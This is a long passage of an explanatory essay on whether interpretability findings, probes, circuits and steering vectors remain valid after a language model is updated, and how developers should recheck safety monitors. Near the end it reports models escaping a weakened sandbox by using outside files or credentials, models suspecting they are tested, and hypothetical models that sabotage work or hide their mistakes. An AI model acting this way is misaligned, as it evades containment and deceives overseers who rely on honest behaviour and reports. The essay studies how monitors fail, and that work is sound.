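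Neither study measured whether a feature's effect had changed. Galichin and colleagues intervened only on the chat model. Minder and colleagues added features to base activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of a reply, adding the more chat-specific half of their selected BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. This shows which features matter to the chat model, but not whether the base model would have used them differently, because the later layers were always the chat model's.

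### Measuring effects at each checkpoint

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each, at checkpoints where performance or activations had shifted. They measured each feature's effect separately at every checkpoint, using that checkpoint's own later layers.

| Model | Training tokens seen at the chosen checkpoints |
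|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

The task was subject–verb agreement, for instance choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". Their output measure *m* is the log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one. With a feature's strength set to zero, a positive indirect effect (IE) on *m* means that the feature was helping the model to choose correctly. They estimated these effects from gradients, because ablating every feature separately would take too long. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is a checkpoint's share of the total:

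RelIE₁ = |IE₁| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|),

with the same formula for checkpoints 2 and 3. A feature that matters equally at all three has shares of about a third each.

To check the relative indirect effect, they used crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints, ablated the ten most important features for each task one at a time, and compared the damage at the two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. In OLMo, the figures were 0.952 and 0.843. The relative indirect effect has an advantage in this test because it estimates what ablation measures. Still, the lower correlations for the decoder norm mean that how much of a feature is present in a checkpoint is an imperfect guide to how much that checkpoint relies on it.

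The measure revealed changes in Pythia between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, even though accuracy stayed about level. Many important features were common to both checkpoints, but many others mattered at only one. Features for broader classes, such as nouns formed from verbs, replaced detectors for particular word endings. Ge and colleagues saw a similar turnover in the smaller Pythia model. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", each of three features was the largest contributor at some point in training, although most features, once formed, lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

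### Feature 3852

In the crosscoder for the Pythia checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, feature 3852 fires on "man", usually as a singular noun but sometimes as part of another word, as in "manned aircraft". Its shares of causal importance at the three checkpoints are 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, so it influenced agreement at the first and third but had almost no influence at the second.

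The verdict on this feature depends on which checkpoints one compares. Applying the two-checkpoint version of the formula to the same shares gives:

| Checkpoints compared | Later checkpoint's share | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion and 4 billion tokens | 0.01 / 0.53 = 0.02 | Specific to the earlier checkpoint |
| 4 billion and 286 billion tokens | 0.46 / 0.47 = 0.98 | Specific to the later checkpoint |
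| 1 billion and 286 billion tokens | 0.46 / 0.98 = 0.47 | Shared |

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would make the feature seem stable throughout. Comparing each version with the original catches slow drift but can miss a gap in the middle.

The shares don't reflect the size of the effects, so effects of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 give the same shares as effects ten times as large. The shares also omit the sign, because the formula uses absolute values. Feature 3852 might have helped the model choose the right verb at 1 billion tokens and pushed it towards the wrong one at 286 billion. The shares therefore show that the feature regained influence on the task, but not that it regained its old effect.

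The low share at 4 billion tokens has at least three possible explanations. The model may have stopped representing "man" at this layer in a form the crosscoder could detect, so that its direction there was close to zero. It may have represented the word as before while its later layers ignored the feature. Or other features may have determined the answer so firmly that this one made no difference. The last explanation fits Pythia's heavy reliance on broad detectors for plural nouns at that checkpoint. The share for a "woman" feature also dipped, with values of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so the change may have affected detectors for individual nouns more widely. Bayazit and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other.

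### One concept or two

Feature 3852 is arguably one concept throughout, because it has a recognisable trigger and the gap concerns only one use. A model can represent "man" without using it for subject–verb agreement. The feature may also have had other uses all along. In the crosscoder for 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, Bayazit and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with "man" that promoted endings such as "-hood" and "-hattan". If feature 3852 promotes similar endings, it could have kept helping the model complete words while it had no influence on verbs.

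One argument against counting the concept as the same throughout is that it failed the causal-role test at 4 billion tokens, if agreement is one of the uses that count. The effect on agreement returned at 286 billion tokens, but that doesn't undo the failure, especially as nobody has shown that the effect had the same sign or passed through the same later layers. The trigger may not have persisted either. The crosscoder computes one strength from all three checkpoints together, so feature 3852 could fire on "man" even if the middle checkpoint contributed nothing. In that case the model would have lost the feature and learned it again, and the crosscoder would have given two similar features the same number.

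Two experiments would narrow the disagreement. Training a probe for "man" on the middle checkpoint alone would show whether the information was still there. Ablating the feature directly at the first and last checkpoints would show whether it had the same effect on the same sentences. If both results supported continuity, it would be natural to call the feature one concept that the model stopped using for a time. Even then, the claim that the model uses the feature for agreement would be true at 1 billion tokens and false at 4 billion, and researchers would have to test it again at 286 billion.

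## Circuits and steering across versions

A feature is one part of a circuit, and an update can change a circuit by replacing a component, altering a connection or adding components that perform the same function. Few circuit studies have compared the geometry of the representations involved, so we often have to infer what a geometric test would have shown.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

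*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how the language model Llama-7B keeps track of objects in boxes. Each prompt places objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completes it correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

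They searched for the responsible attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on a prompt but replaced what one head passes to another with its value from a scrambled prompt. If the right answer became less likely, that connection mattered. The search left 72 heads in four groups. When they replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the model still reached 66%.

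Prakash and colleagues tested what each group does by copying its outputs from one prompt into another. For example, a prompt might put a document, a pot and a cross in three boxes and ask what is in the first. The copied outputs come from a prompt that has different objects and asks about the third box. If the model then answers "cross", the third object in its own prompt, the group carries the object's position and not its name. Two of the groups mainly carried position, and another used the position to retrieve the name. The fourth seemed to read the text around the earlier mention of the box, but the only evidence for this is its attention pattern.

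They then tested the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1%. The groups also had the same functions in every version. But a new search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72 and added others with the same functions. The old explanation would therefore describe Goat's method correctly but omit more than half of the heads that carry it out.

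Finally, Prakash and colleagues ran Llama-7B and the fine-tuned model on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the fine-tuned model's name-fetching heads into Llama-7B was enough to raise it to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The study didn't measure angles or distances, but this result is indirect evidence about them. Patching between versions without a map works only if the old model's later layers can use the new vectors as they are. In the stretched network described earlier, the same kind of patch gave the wrong score. The representations therefore probably stayed close to their old positions in the directions that the later layers read, although Prakash and colleagues remark that the fine-tuned models could have used completely different subspaces. The experiment doesn't show whether the representations moved in other directions.

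A successful patch also doesn't show which part of the activation made the difference. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes an experiment on Fourier planes, in which a model represents a quantity by sines and cosines, like a position on a circle. Copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in these planes into the base model raised its accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. With 16 such directions, the base model reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. A geometric test limited to the Fourier planes would have missed most of the fine-tuned model's improvement.

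### The same steps in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits in the Pythia models through all 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the fully trained Pythia-160m, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to direct attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

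The heads that carried out these steps changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", also changed. The main one, in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about level.

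To test whether the steps themselves had changed, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads that behaved like each type at each checkpoint. They ablated those heads and divided the effect by the effect of ablating every head that could influence the same step. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads together. It stayed stable even when individual heads changed function, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A share of 50% still allows for a good deal of other computation. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of methods.

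Whether the mechanism survived therefore depends on how specifically we describe it. The claim "head 6 in layer 4 copies the name" was true at 10 billion tokens but false at 40 billion, while "some heads copy the name that occurs only once" was true at both. The broader claim stays true through more updates, but it's less useful to a developer who wants to know which component to watch. The broadest claim, "the model answers 'Mary'", stays true through any update that preserves the outputs, but it doesn't describe a mechanism.

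Tigges and colleagues didn't measure geometry. A geometric test on the outputs of head 6 would very likely have detected a change when the head stopped copying names, even though the model's overall method stayed the same.

### Updates that train the behaviour itself

None of the fine-tuning data in the study by Prakash and colleagues was about objects in boxes, and the base model could already do the task fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that this makes continuity more likely. They fine-tuned models directly on mathematical tasks that the base models did badly, and defined each circuit as the 5% of connections with the largest estimated effect on the output. The circuit's components changed little during training, while its connections changed, relative to their number, two to three times as much.

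Part of this turnover may come from the cutoff, since a small change in a connection's score can move it into or out of the top 5%. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) also defines circuits as the top 5% of connections in its study of anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. The circuits of base and instruction-tuned models shared many connections, almost as many as the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model.

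Post-training usually targets refusal directly. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, each in three ways. The first method had the model imitate example answers, the second added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and the third, preference optimisation, taught the model to favour a good answer over a bad one. Unusually, they measured both the geometry and the causal role of components.

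The geometric test compared the refusal direction, again a difference of averages, across versions. For all three base models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The directions in the imitation and preference versions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning version's.

To test the causal role, they patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much each component affected refusal. The table lists the component with the largest effect. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

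| Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention head, layer 30 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MLP, layer 40 | MLP, layer 39 | MLP, layer 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | MLP, layer 32 | MLP, layer 31 | MLP, layer 32 |

In Gemma and Qwen, the reasoning version differs from the other two on both tests. Qwen's leading MLP supported refusal in the imitation and preference versions, but the leading MLP in the reasoning version worked against it. In Gemma's imitation and preference versions, many components contributed almost equally, so which ones ranked highest means little. Contributions were much more uneven in the reasoning version.

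In Llama, the tests conflict on which version the preference version most resembles. Its direction is closer to the imitation version's, but its components are more like the reasoning version's, because the preference and reasoning versions both rely mostly on MLPs. A developer who used the angles between directions to guess which two versions refuse in the most similar way would have picked the wrong pair, at least judging by components.

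These differences may have causes other than the training method. Nguyen and colleagues trained the preference versions on 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset, and the others on 20,000 prompts, of which only 4,000 concerned safety. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen also write out their reasoning before they answer. They may therefore make part of their decision in the written text, which would change the results of patching elsewhere.

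Patching between checkpoints can also show where in a prompt the change took effect. *Represented but misread* applied it to judgements about negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Italy". Newly trained probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models made no use of this information in their answers. Post-training repaired the answers. From the middle layers onwards, this repair could be transferred between checkpoints by copying the activations at the tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, activations at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models examined. Probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this change in how the models used the information.

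### Steering built into the weights

Steering normally happens while the model runs, but a developer can also build it into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, first presented at an ICLR workshop, did this with a direction *d* for brief answers. They replaced each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with

*W*′ = *W* + *a*(*dd*ᵀ*W*),

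where *d* has length 1. This multiplies whatever *W* writes along *d* by 1 + *a* and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

They steered five chat models and then trained all the weights further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning against a model that scores replies. Neither dataset contained much that directly opposed brevity. The table gives the average length in tokens of answers to prompts asking for a very brief summary.

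| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then example answers | Steered, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Brevity survived reinforcement learning in every model. After training on example answers, it survived in the three Llama models, mostly disappeared in Qwen and disappeared completely in SOLAR.

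The edit persisted in every case. Glass and colleagues measured how far the size of *d*ᵀ*W* had returned to its original value, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Recovery for the brevity edit never exceeded 0.001, so if the edit had raised the size from 1 to 1.5, it would have stayed at 1.4995 or higher. SOLAR's answers therefore returned to their old length even though the edit was almost unchanged.

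Inspecting the weights would have given the wrong answer about SOLAR's behaviour. A geometric test on the activations might have done better, because *W*′ can write less along *d* when its inputs from earlier layers change, even if its weights are intact. Glass and colleagues didn't run such a test. They suggest that the models developed other pathways around the edit, but they didn't trace any.

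The SOLAR result also lacks a control. Reinforcement learning without steering left the five models' answers at 95.9 tokens on average, so steering explains most of the brevity in the last column. Glass and colleagues don't report the length of unsteered answers after training on example answers. If that training makes SOLAR's unsteered answers much longer, steering could still be shortening them as much as before.

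They also steered a second behaviour, and about 0.1% of the example answers directly opposed it. Training on the examples removed 69% of the steering effect on average but only about 1% of the edit. This fits their view that steering fades when later training works against it, though they didn't test that view by varying the number of opposing examples.

A developer can instead keep the steering vectors separate and add them to another version. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tried this with vectors trained to improve mathematical performance. Base models given vectors from a related instruction-tuned or mathematical model gained 28% to 74% as much as they did from their own vectors. Some of the vectors' role had carried over, but this measure doesn't distinguish a rotated direction from a change in how the model reads that direction.

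### Features carried between model sizes

When the new model's activations have a different number of dimensions, the old vectors can't be used directly. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the activations of smaller and larger models from the same family. They fitted the maps to reproduce activations rather than correct answers, which avoids the main weakness of stitching. The map's matrix *P* converts a direction *v* in the small model to *vP* in the large one.

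The maps were tested by feeding the small model's mapped activations into the large model's later layers and measuring the error in predicting the next token (lower is better). For GPT-2, the joined model's error was 3.08, about the same as the small model's 3.07 but worse than the large model's 2.77. For Gemma-2, it was 3.28, worse than both the small model (2.52) and the large one (2.36). The GPT-2 pair therefore comes closer to passing an affine test than the Gemma-2 pair.

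Probes transferred well between two small Pythia models and were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger one. Transferred dictionaries beat random ones but were clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the larger model, partly because they cover only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. They were more useful as a starting point for training a new dictionary, which reduced the computation needed by 30% to 50%.

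Steering vectors transferred less consistently. Chen and colleagues used a single affine map to transfer vectors that make Gemma reply in a particular language. Some worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors and others hardly worked at all, with better results for more common languages. A score for the map as a whole couldn't have shown which languages would fail.

They also compared kinds of features in GPT-2. For each feature, they multiplied its strength by its direct contribution to the score of the next token, and correlated these products between the two models. Structural features, such as one that fires on the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features, such as one for food, tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The correlation only approximates causal role, since it leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

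Three features with more specialised functions kept their characteristic properties after the move. Two were entropy features, which are associated with how confident a model's predictions are. Their vectors were still unusually long and still pointed mostly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. These properties are geometric, however, and Chen and colleagues didn't report ablating the two features.

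Chen and colleagues did intervene on the third feature, which switches off an attention head by drawing its attention to the first token of the text. Removing the feature's contribution to the head's input reduced attention to that token in the small model, and also for a head in the large one. But in the large model the feature also had the opposite effect, switching attention on, and they have no explanation for this. The feature had kept its old role, but someone who tested only the new effect would have concluded that the role had reversed.

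## Which test should govern which finding

When Chen and colleagues transferred an attention feature to a larger model, it had both its original effect and the opposite one. A developer could handle such cases by always relying on the geometric test, always relying on the causal-role test, or choosing the test based on the finding they want to carry over.

### Geometry first

The case for geometry starts from how a monitor works:

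1. A deployed probe computes its score from the coordinates of an activation.
2. So it keeps working if the geometry stays the same, and fails if the geometry changes.
3. Developers can compare geometry on unlabelled text, without getting the model to do anything harmful.
4. So a geometric test should decide whether to reuse a finding.

Every linear probe does read coordinates, but it doesn't follow that the probe depends on the geometry as a whole. Suppose an update changes every activation by the same affine map, *h*′ = *Ah* + *t*. The old probe then gives

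*w*·*h*′ + *b* = (*A*ᵀ*w*)·*h* + *w*·*t* + *b*.

If the activations fill the space, the new score equals the old score for every activation only when *A*ᵀ*w* = *w* and *w*·*t* = 0. With 4,096 dimensions, these conditions amount to 4,097 equations, while the map contains almost 16.8 million numbers. An update can therefore satisfy every equation and still change most distances and angles. A shift *t*, which CKA ignores, can also violate the second condition, as probably happened between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1.

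A probe can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code. The model was the same in both cases, so no test that compares versions of the model could have detected the problem.

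The third premise is mostly right, and it is the best reason to use geometric tests. Comparing whole layers requires no labels, although finding the direction for one concept usually does. Some evidence also suggests that geometric change is a useful warning. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness while a model played different personas. Differences between the directions corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes worked. The experiment changed the prompt, not the weights, but it suggests that developers can use geometry to choose what to investigate, though not that they should rely on it to decide whether a concept is the same.

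### Role first

The rival argument starts from why anyone studies a model's internals:

1. A finding about a concept matters because of what it tells us about the model's behaviour.
2. Geometry can change while behaviour stays the same, and behaviour can change while geometry stays the same.
3. So only a causal-role test can show that a finding still holds.
4. So only a causal-role test can justify reusing it.

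The second premise has strong support from the mathematics and the experiments, but the first is false for many monitors. The Gemini probes detect what a user is asking for, which matters whatever the model does next. If an update made Gemini answer requests for cyberattacks instead of refusing them, a role test would detect a change. On this argument, Google would then have to withdraw its monitor, even though it would need it more than before. The argument could also lead a developer to keep a probe that no longer works, because rotating a network can break the old probe without changing the result of the role test.

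Role tests are therefore decisive only for findings about what the model does with a concept. Even for those, a successful intervention supports less than researchers often claim. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and use refusal as their example:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer |
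| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusals under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if they had been different? | The change would have caused a refusal in this run |

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half the claims to assert more than the method supported. They counted verbs such as "encodes" as causal, which the original researchers may not have intended, so the figure reflects loose wording more than false findings. But loose wording causes trouble after an update, because a developer can't recheck a claim without knowing what it meant.

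### Purpose first

On the third view, the developer begins with the claim:

1. Whatever a developer carries over implies some claim about the new version.
2. An update can make one such claim false and leave others true.
3. A test supports a claim only if it would probably have given a different result had the claim been false.
4. So the claim should determine the test.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, because some monitors fail while fresh probes succeed, and some features persist while their use changes. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the third with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't. Similarly, comparing hidden activations can't reveal that an update has swapped the rows of the readout.

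Joshi and colleagues also suggest how precisely a method has to recover a model's concepts for different tasks. For binary classification, they think recovering the activations up to an affine map is enough. Steering may require separating one group of related concepts from the others, though concepts within the group can stay mixed. Knowledge editing requires separating every concept, since correcting a model's answer about the capital of Australia shouldn't change its answers about Austria. They leave open which of these requirements are sufficient in practice. The classification requirement assumes that the developer can train a new probe.

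Applied to the four things a developer may want to carry over, the purpose-first view gives the following requirements.

| Carried over | What has to hold in the new version | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector | Its error rates are acceptable at the old threshold, on the inputs users now send | Run it on labelled prompts |
| Claim of representation | A simple probe can still read the concept | Train a fresh probe and compare it with controls |
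| Claim of use | Changing the concept's activation still changes the behaviour by a similar amount | Ablate and patch in the new version |
| Explanation | The named parts still perform the named steps, and other parts contribute little | Intervene on the parts and search for new ones |

**A frozen detector** doesn't need either test for sameness, because the developer can measure its errors directly. Which errors are acceptable depends on their consequences. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. With their earlier weight of 1 for missed attacks, the type of probe they eventually selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and flagged 0.2% of ordinary requests. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6% and flagged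 0.7%. Two companies could therefore see the same change in scores and reasonably disagree about whether the detector still works well enough after the update.

Measuring the AUC isn't enough. In one comparison of monitors for AI agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), the monitor with the best AUC caught nothing at the setting meant to allow 5% false alarms.

**A claim of representation** still holds if a newly trained probe works, even if the old vector is useless. Training a new probe can take little data or time. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) refitted a detector to nine models from three families, using ten pairs of examples each time, and refitting took seconds with stored activations. A company may therefore prefer to keep its labelled examples and training procedure and discard the old vector. But a flexible probe can also fit labels that have nothing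 to do with the model's representations. To check for this, Joshi and colleagues point to control tasks, in which researchers assign labels at random and measure how well a probe can learn them. The test prompts should also include harmless requests with alarming words, or the new probe may repeat the old probe's mistake.

**A claim that the model uses a concept** requires two interventions on the updated model, patching the concept into harmless prompts and ablating it on harmful ones. An update can preserve the result of one and not the other, so the developer has to say which results the original finding included.

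**An explanation** has to specify its level of detail before anyone can test whether it survived an update. Williams and colleagues compare levels of explanation in biology, where one account treats a neuron's firing as a single step and another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. An explanation of a language model may name the attention heads involved or only the steps. Researchers also have to check for new parts as well as test the old ones, because an update can add parts, as arithmetic training did in Llama-7B.

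### Whether it is still the same concept

A list of purposes doesn't determine whether the new version has the same concept. If the detector still works and the claim that the model represents the concept still holds, but the claim that the model uses it fails, the developer can't tell from these three results whether the concept is the same.

The lack of a verdict on whether the concept is the same seems to matter because developers rely on a monitor far beyond the prompts they tested. Suppose the old version of the model represented harmfulness, while the new one represents a list of suspicious phrases that happens to give the same results on 5,000 stored prompts. The two will give different results on an unusual request. If the developer knew that the concept was the same, they would have some reason to expect the monitor to work as before on untested requests.

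But the developer could only have learned that the concept was the same from tests on a limited set of prompts, so the verdict would summarise that evidence without adding to it. To become more confident about untested requests, the developer would need to test cases where harmfulness and its likely substitutes don't occur together, such as harmful requests in polite language or in a code.

Similarly, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations that would also solve the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They are responding to a pragmatic view, proposed by Neel Nanda and others in 2025, that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues borrow the term "transportability" from causal inference for the question of when a causal finding from one setting holds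 in another. Answering that question after an update means listing what differs between the tests and deployment, such as the weights, prompt format, conversation length and kinds of users.

We can therefore decide whether to reuse a finding without deciding whether the concept is the same. A company that knows its monitor's error rates on a well-chosen set of prompts wouldn't change the threshold if it learned that philosophers consider the concept the same. Given holism, philosophers might also take a long time to agree. The question still matters for other purposes. Someone writing the history of a model's training has to decide whether feature 3852 was one concept that went unused for a while or two similar ones, and decisions about reuse won't settle that.

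### Behaviour that rarely occurs

A more practical difficulty is that role tests work only if the behaviour occurs. If a model sabotages its work once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing it at all. Testers can design scenarios that make such behaviour more common, but this gets harder as models improve. Anthropic tested its Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox (an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In 1,800 scenarios, that would be about 700 cases for Mythos 5 and 56 for Mythos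 5.2. The decline is good for safety, but it leaves researchers far fewer cases in which to study what causes the behaviour.

Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of earlier Claude models, except Fable 5.2, which shares its weights. Anthropic says this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It would also affect causal-role tests, because a concept may have different effects when a model treats its situation as a test.

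Geometric tests avoid only part of this difficulty. A tester can compare directions without letting the model do anything dangerous, but finding the direction for sabotage requires examples of sabotage or something similar. Researchers often get these examples by instructing a model to misbehave, and the resulting direction may not match the one involved when a model misbehaves unprompted.

When no causal-role test is possible, a geometric comparison may be the best evidence available. A false alarm, such as flagging a direction that turned by 35 degrees while its probe kept working, leads to extra testing, but missing a threshold shift can leave a broken monitor in service. So a large geometric change is a good reason to test further, and the other tests are still worth running when the change is small.

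### What developers report

Anthropic and Google have both described safeguards that use probes. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives efficiency as Anthropic's reason for building its safeguards. Google's published tests, by Kramár and colleagues, cover changes in the inputs but not in the model version. Kramár and colleagues also found that combining a probe with a language model, which handled the roughly 8% of requests the probe was uncertain about, gave a lower error rate than using either alone.

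Anthropic's release documents describe safeguards by what they block. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says the model's safeguards should block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, except for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's safeguards, which Anthropic calls equally robust, produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1's in early testing. Anthropic also adjusts safeguards between releases. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85%.

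These figures are close to the evidence needed to judge a detector on the purpose-first view, since they measure its results in use. But a monitor that had failed open would also block less, so fewer blocks are reassuring only alongside evidence that the safeguards still catch harmful requests. Outsiders also can't tell from the figures whether the company refitted a probe, moved a threshold or changed some other part of the system.

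Acceptable error rates can differ even when the model is the same, as it is for Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology so that everyone can use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A threshold that suits the public may be far too strict for a hospital's researchers.

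Duan recommends that developers recheck their monitors by default after any fine-tuning, use predicted losses to decide which to check first, and repair them by realignment. The first two recommendations fit the evidence well. Realignment is less suitable as a default because it often failed to restore the false-positive rate in Shire and Kim's tests, while setting a new threshold usually restored it.

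### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company fine-tunes its chat model on customer-service conversations and starts accepting much longer documents. It wants to keep its harmfulness monitor and three findings about the old version: that the model represents harmfulness, that it relies on this representation to refuse requests, and that 12 attention heads carry the signal.

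Before the update, the company writes down its limits. The monitor may flag at most 1.5% of benign requests and must catch at least 65% of harmful ones. The effect of an intervention on refusals may change by at most 10 percentage points.

| Measurement, in order | Old version | New version | What the result permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged, old threshold | 1.0% | 3.4% | No reuse at the old threshold |
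| Benign prompts flagged, new threshold | – | 1.1% | Reuse, if detection is good enough |
| Short harmful prompts caught, new threshold | 74% (old threshold) | 71% | Reuse on short prompts |
| Harmful requests caught in long documents | Not tested | 9% | No reuse on long documents |
| AUC of a freshly trained probe | 0.95 | 0.95 | The claim that the model represents harmfulness |
| Rise in refusals after patching harmfulness into harmless prompts | 55 points | 51 points | The claim that harmfulness can cause refusals |
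| Fall in refusals after ablating harmfulness | 62 points | 22 points | No claim that the model relies on it |

The company starts with benign prompts because it has 10,000 of them stored and needs no new labels. At a million benign requests a day, the old threshold would now produce 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. The company sets a new threshold on half of the stored prompts and checks it on the other half.

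Next the company runs 400 short harmful prompts, and the monitor catches 284. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 66% and 76%. That whole range is above the limit, so the monitor can go back into service for short prompts. For long documents, the company uses a separate language model as a classifier until it has a better probe. The old version might have done just as badly on long documents, but that doesn't affect the decision.

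The fresh probe also does much better than probes trained on random labels, so the claim that the model represents harmfulness still holds. The interventions show that harmfulness can still trigger a refusal, but removing it no longer prevents most refusals. The harmfulness direction has turned by 28 degrees, so the company first checks whether it ablated the wrong direction. Ablating the old direction reduces refusals by 18 points and ablating the new one by 22, so the rotation explains little of the change. Other parts of the model may be compensating, or the fine-tuned model may have learned a second route to refusal.

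Whatever the reason, the company has to withdraw the claim that the model relies on this representation. It can keep the monitor, which never depended on that claim. It also postpones the search for a new circuit, which would take a lot of work, and labels the 12-head explanation as applying only to the old version.

The company has a second monitor, a probe that detects when the model hides mistakes in its own work. To train it, the company told the old version to hide mistakes and used the resulting replies. The new version hides no mistakes in 3,000 test runs without such an instruction, so there are no cases of spontaneous concealment on which to run a role test. Such concealment could still occur, because zero cases in 3,000 runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%, or 1,000 replies a day.

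Here the company falls back on geometry and measures the concealment direction in both versions, again using instructed replies. The direction has turned by 40 degrees, while thirty directions for unrelated properties have turned by only 10 to 15 degrees, so the fine-tuning seems to have changed something about concealment in particular. The company retrains the probe on instructed replies from the new version and keeps it as an additional alarm, but doesn't treat the absence of alarms as evidence that the model is honest. Staff check a random sample of replies every week.
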